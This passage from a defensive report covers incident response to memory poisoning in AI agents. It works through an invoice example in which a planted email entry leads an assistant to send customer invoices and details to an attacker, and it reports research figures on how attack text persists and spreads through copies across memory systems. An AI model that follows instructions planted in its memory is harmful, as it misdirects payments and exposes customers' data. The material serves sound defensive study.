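7. A search for email 907 and other messages from the same sender shows whether any other assistant read them.

If an assistant loads its whole memory into every session, every entry will be listed as an input to every action. Step 2 then narrows the search much less, so the team has to rely more on repeating the task without the suspect entries.

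### How long to keep the records

The earlier rule for log retention depends on dormancy, which nobody knows in advance. An entry can stay dormant for as long as it exists, so a safer rule is:

retention of write record ≥ longest life of the entry and its copies + time to notice and investigate

In the invoice example, the company took 90 days to notice the harm and suspect the assistant. If entries can last 365 days, it needs to keep write records for at least 455 days. With a 30-day limit on entries and their copies, it needs to keep them for at least 120 days. If entries never expire, no fixed period is long enough, so the company should keep each write record until 90 days after the entry and its last copy are gone.

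Privacy law, however, can limit how long a company keeps detailed logs. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows a company to keep personal data in identifiable form only as long as the purpose requires, and it lets people demand erasure in many circumstances. A log of everything an assistant read would contain personal data about staff, customers and people who never used the assistant, and it would be valuable to a thief. Someone who asks the company to delete a fact gains little if the full text stays in a log for another year.

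Security teams also have good reason to keep the records an investigation needs, which amount to much less than the full text of every session. Without those records, the company may be unable to work out whose information the assistant sent to an attacker. Protecting systems is a legitimate purpose, and the right to erasure has exceptions, such as for legal claims.

A workable compromise is to keep different parts of the record for different periods:

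| Record | How long to keep it | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Full text of sessions and outside documents in the log | 30 to 90 days | Recent incidents |
| Text of an entry | As long as the entry exists | The assistant's work |
| Numbers, dates, write channel, inputs, source label and hash | 90 days after the entry and its last copy are gone | Tracing old entries and finding copies |
| Evidence from a confirmed incident | Until the investigation and any legal claims end | Investigation, in a separate store with restricted access |

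By day 104, this company would have deleted the full text of session 88. The investigator could still trace entry 52 to email 907 and find entry 90, but would need the mail archive to see the email's wording.

Anyone who has the ordinary hash of an eight-digit account number can recover the number by trying all 100 million possibilities. A keyed hash, which requires a secret to compute, prevents this as long as the company protects the secret. Either kind of hash matches only identical text, so the company still needs the list of inputs to find reworded copies. Under the GDPR, a keyed hash or session number can still count as personal data, so these records need a retention limit too.

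*MutMem* (2026) goes further and leaves hashes out of the signed receipt for wiping an entire store, recording only counts and categories of what the operator deleted. This is better for privacy, but an investigator who later finds a suspicious text in a backup cannot use the receipt to check whether the text came from that store.

The memory software may also undermine the policy. Ameur and colleagues read the code of Mem0 version 2.2.1 and found that deleting a memory writes its old text into a history table. This record could help an investigator, but it also keeps text that a person may have asked to have deleted.

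### Why copies survive a deletion

Yang and colleagues distinguish two ways attack text can reappear. In persistence, the system retrieves an entry created by the original write. In propagation, it retrieves a later copy, or an older entry that it has since rewritten to include the attack text. Copies can arise when an agent follows a planted entry and the memory system saves a record of that session.

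The table covers optimised attacks on an agent running GPT-5.6-Luna. It gives shares of the later sessions that retrieved attack text.

| Memory system | Original only | Copies or rewritten entries only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 37.16% | 13.29% | 49.55% |
| Graphiti | 62.67% | 17.51% | 19.82% |
| Letta | 46.48% | 0.59% | 52.93% |
| Mem0 | 53.94% | 4.33% | 41.73% |
| Memora | 47.72% | 12.46% | 39.82% |

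On A-MEM, deleting only the original entry after copies had formed would have left attack text in about 63% of these sessions. Deleting the original before the next session could have prevented the copies. When the researchers used attack text they had not optimised, copies formed in about 40% of sessions on A-MEM. Products may produce more copies than these tests did, because the researchers kept retrieved memories out of what each session wrote back to the store.

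In a study that Lin and colleagues describe, agents learned new skills from old ones. Removing the harmful original skills recovered little of the lost performance. Also removing all the skills descended from them recovered more, but not all of it, and that test assumed perfect knowledge of which skills were descendants.

### The response, in order

There is little published practice to follow. In June 2026, *Always-On Agents* found that only 27 of the 435 works it surveyed offered any way to roll back memory. The steps below combine the available research with ordinary incident response.

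1. Stop automatic loading. Turn off memory retrieval, new writes and scheduled tasks for every agent that reads the store. Block the original document too, since some agents rebuilt a planted rule from it when they lost access to memory.
2. Preserve the store. Before deleting anything, copy the entries, search indexes, history tables, configuration files and logs, and suspend routine deletion. If a vendor runs the store, ask it to do the same.
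3. Find the earliest bad write. Follow the inputs back from the harmful action, then look for other entries from the same source. Without such records, the team can search daily snapshots by halving the period each time. It would need to check about seven snapshots to cover 104 days, provided that the entry stayed in the store once written.
4. Remove the descendants. Move the entry and everything derived from it out of the agent's reach, including summaries, skills and shared copies. Quarantine is safer than immediate deletion because staff can restore an entry they removed by mistake.
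5. Restore from a snapshot if the trace is incomplete. Choose one from before the earliest bad write, and check later entries before adding them back. Mark newer backups as contaminated, so that nobody restores the planted entry after a disk failure.
6. Replay tests. On an isolated copy, repeat the task that went wrong and several related ones, and let any background memory process run in between. Check that the agent still knows the true facts it needs.
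7. Review the actions taken in between. List every payment, message, code change and change to access rights since the earliest bad write for which the agent had the entry or a copy in its context window. The company may have to recover money, correct records or notify people.

The team should also record what it could not check. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) points out that a recovery covers only the descendants someone has discovered. It recommends an incident record that lists the stores and descendants checked, the tests performed, the places investigators could not reach, and any matches that remain. In the invoice example, the record might state that the team removed entries 52 and 90 but could not inspect the vendor's backups.

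### What cleaning and rollback lose

Asking the agent to clean its own memory is unreliable. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) planted false or harmful memories in 24 combinations of agent, model and memory system, then asked the agents to repair their memory without naming the bad entry. The agents removed or neutralised the bad entry in 86.3% of cases, kept every required true memory in 62.5%, and did both in only 56.1%. Checking only whether the bad entry was gone would therefore have missed many cases in which the agent lost true memories.

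The results also varied with the software around the model. With GPT-5.5 and A-MEM, OpenClaw made a full repair in 93.26% of cases and Hermes in 23.97%. Each combination ran each case once. A person who already knows which entry to remove should do better than these agents.

Source labels make cleaning easier. Munirathinam (2026), in *memorywire*, planted 30 bad entries in a store and compared seven clean-up procedures. The score, from 0 to 1, combined how well each procedure removed bad entries, kept useful ones, and stopped the bad ones from coming back. Doing nothing and wiping the whole store both scored zero. Deleting everything from untrusted sources did best, at 0.64, while the content detectors from OWASP's Agent Memory Guard scored 0.036. No automatic procedure that spared the rest of the store could remove a malicious instruction embedded in a true entry from a trusted source, so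 the tool sets such entries aside for a person to review. Munirathinam built both the tool and the benchmark, so an independent test would be useful.

Following every recorded input has its own cost. If each original message has a chance p of deletion, and the model saw f messages when it wrote an entry, the chance that the entry survives is:

(1 − p)^f

If 1% of messages are deleted (p = 1%), about 4% of entries should be lost when each draws on four messages (f = 4), and about 78% when each draws on 150. The experiments by Ameur and colleagues came close to these figures. Deleting 1% of messages erased 3.8% of derived memories when the model worked from four messages at a time, and 73.0% when it summarised whole sessions. The system can write new summaries from the remaining messages, using one model call per affected session or group of messages. A company can therefore limit repair work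 by having its assistant write memories from small pieces of text.

A full rollback needs no record of inputs, and it removes even undetected bad entries if they were saved after the snapshot. But it also removes every true entry saved in that period. If the clerk's assistant saved five facts each working day, a rollback on day 104 would discard about 370 entries to remove two. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) proposes a narrower repair that traces what depended on the bad memory, keeps anything with independent trusted support, and repeats only the affected steps.

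A rollback can also undo legitimate deletions. If an employee had a home address erased on day 50, a snapshot from before day 0 would bring it back. Lin and colleagues therefore require that:

restored memory = P_t(memory at t₀)

Here t₀ is the time of the snapshot, and P_t applies the deletions and access rules in force at the current time t. To meet this requirement, the company needs to keep a list of past deletions outside the snapshot. The list can identify entries by number, without their text.

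Repairing the memory does not undo what the agent has already done outside it. Deleting entries 52 and 90 would stop the next batch of invoices from being misdirected, but the company would still have to resend the three earlier batches and inform the affected customers of who had received their details.
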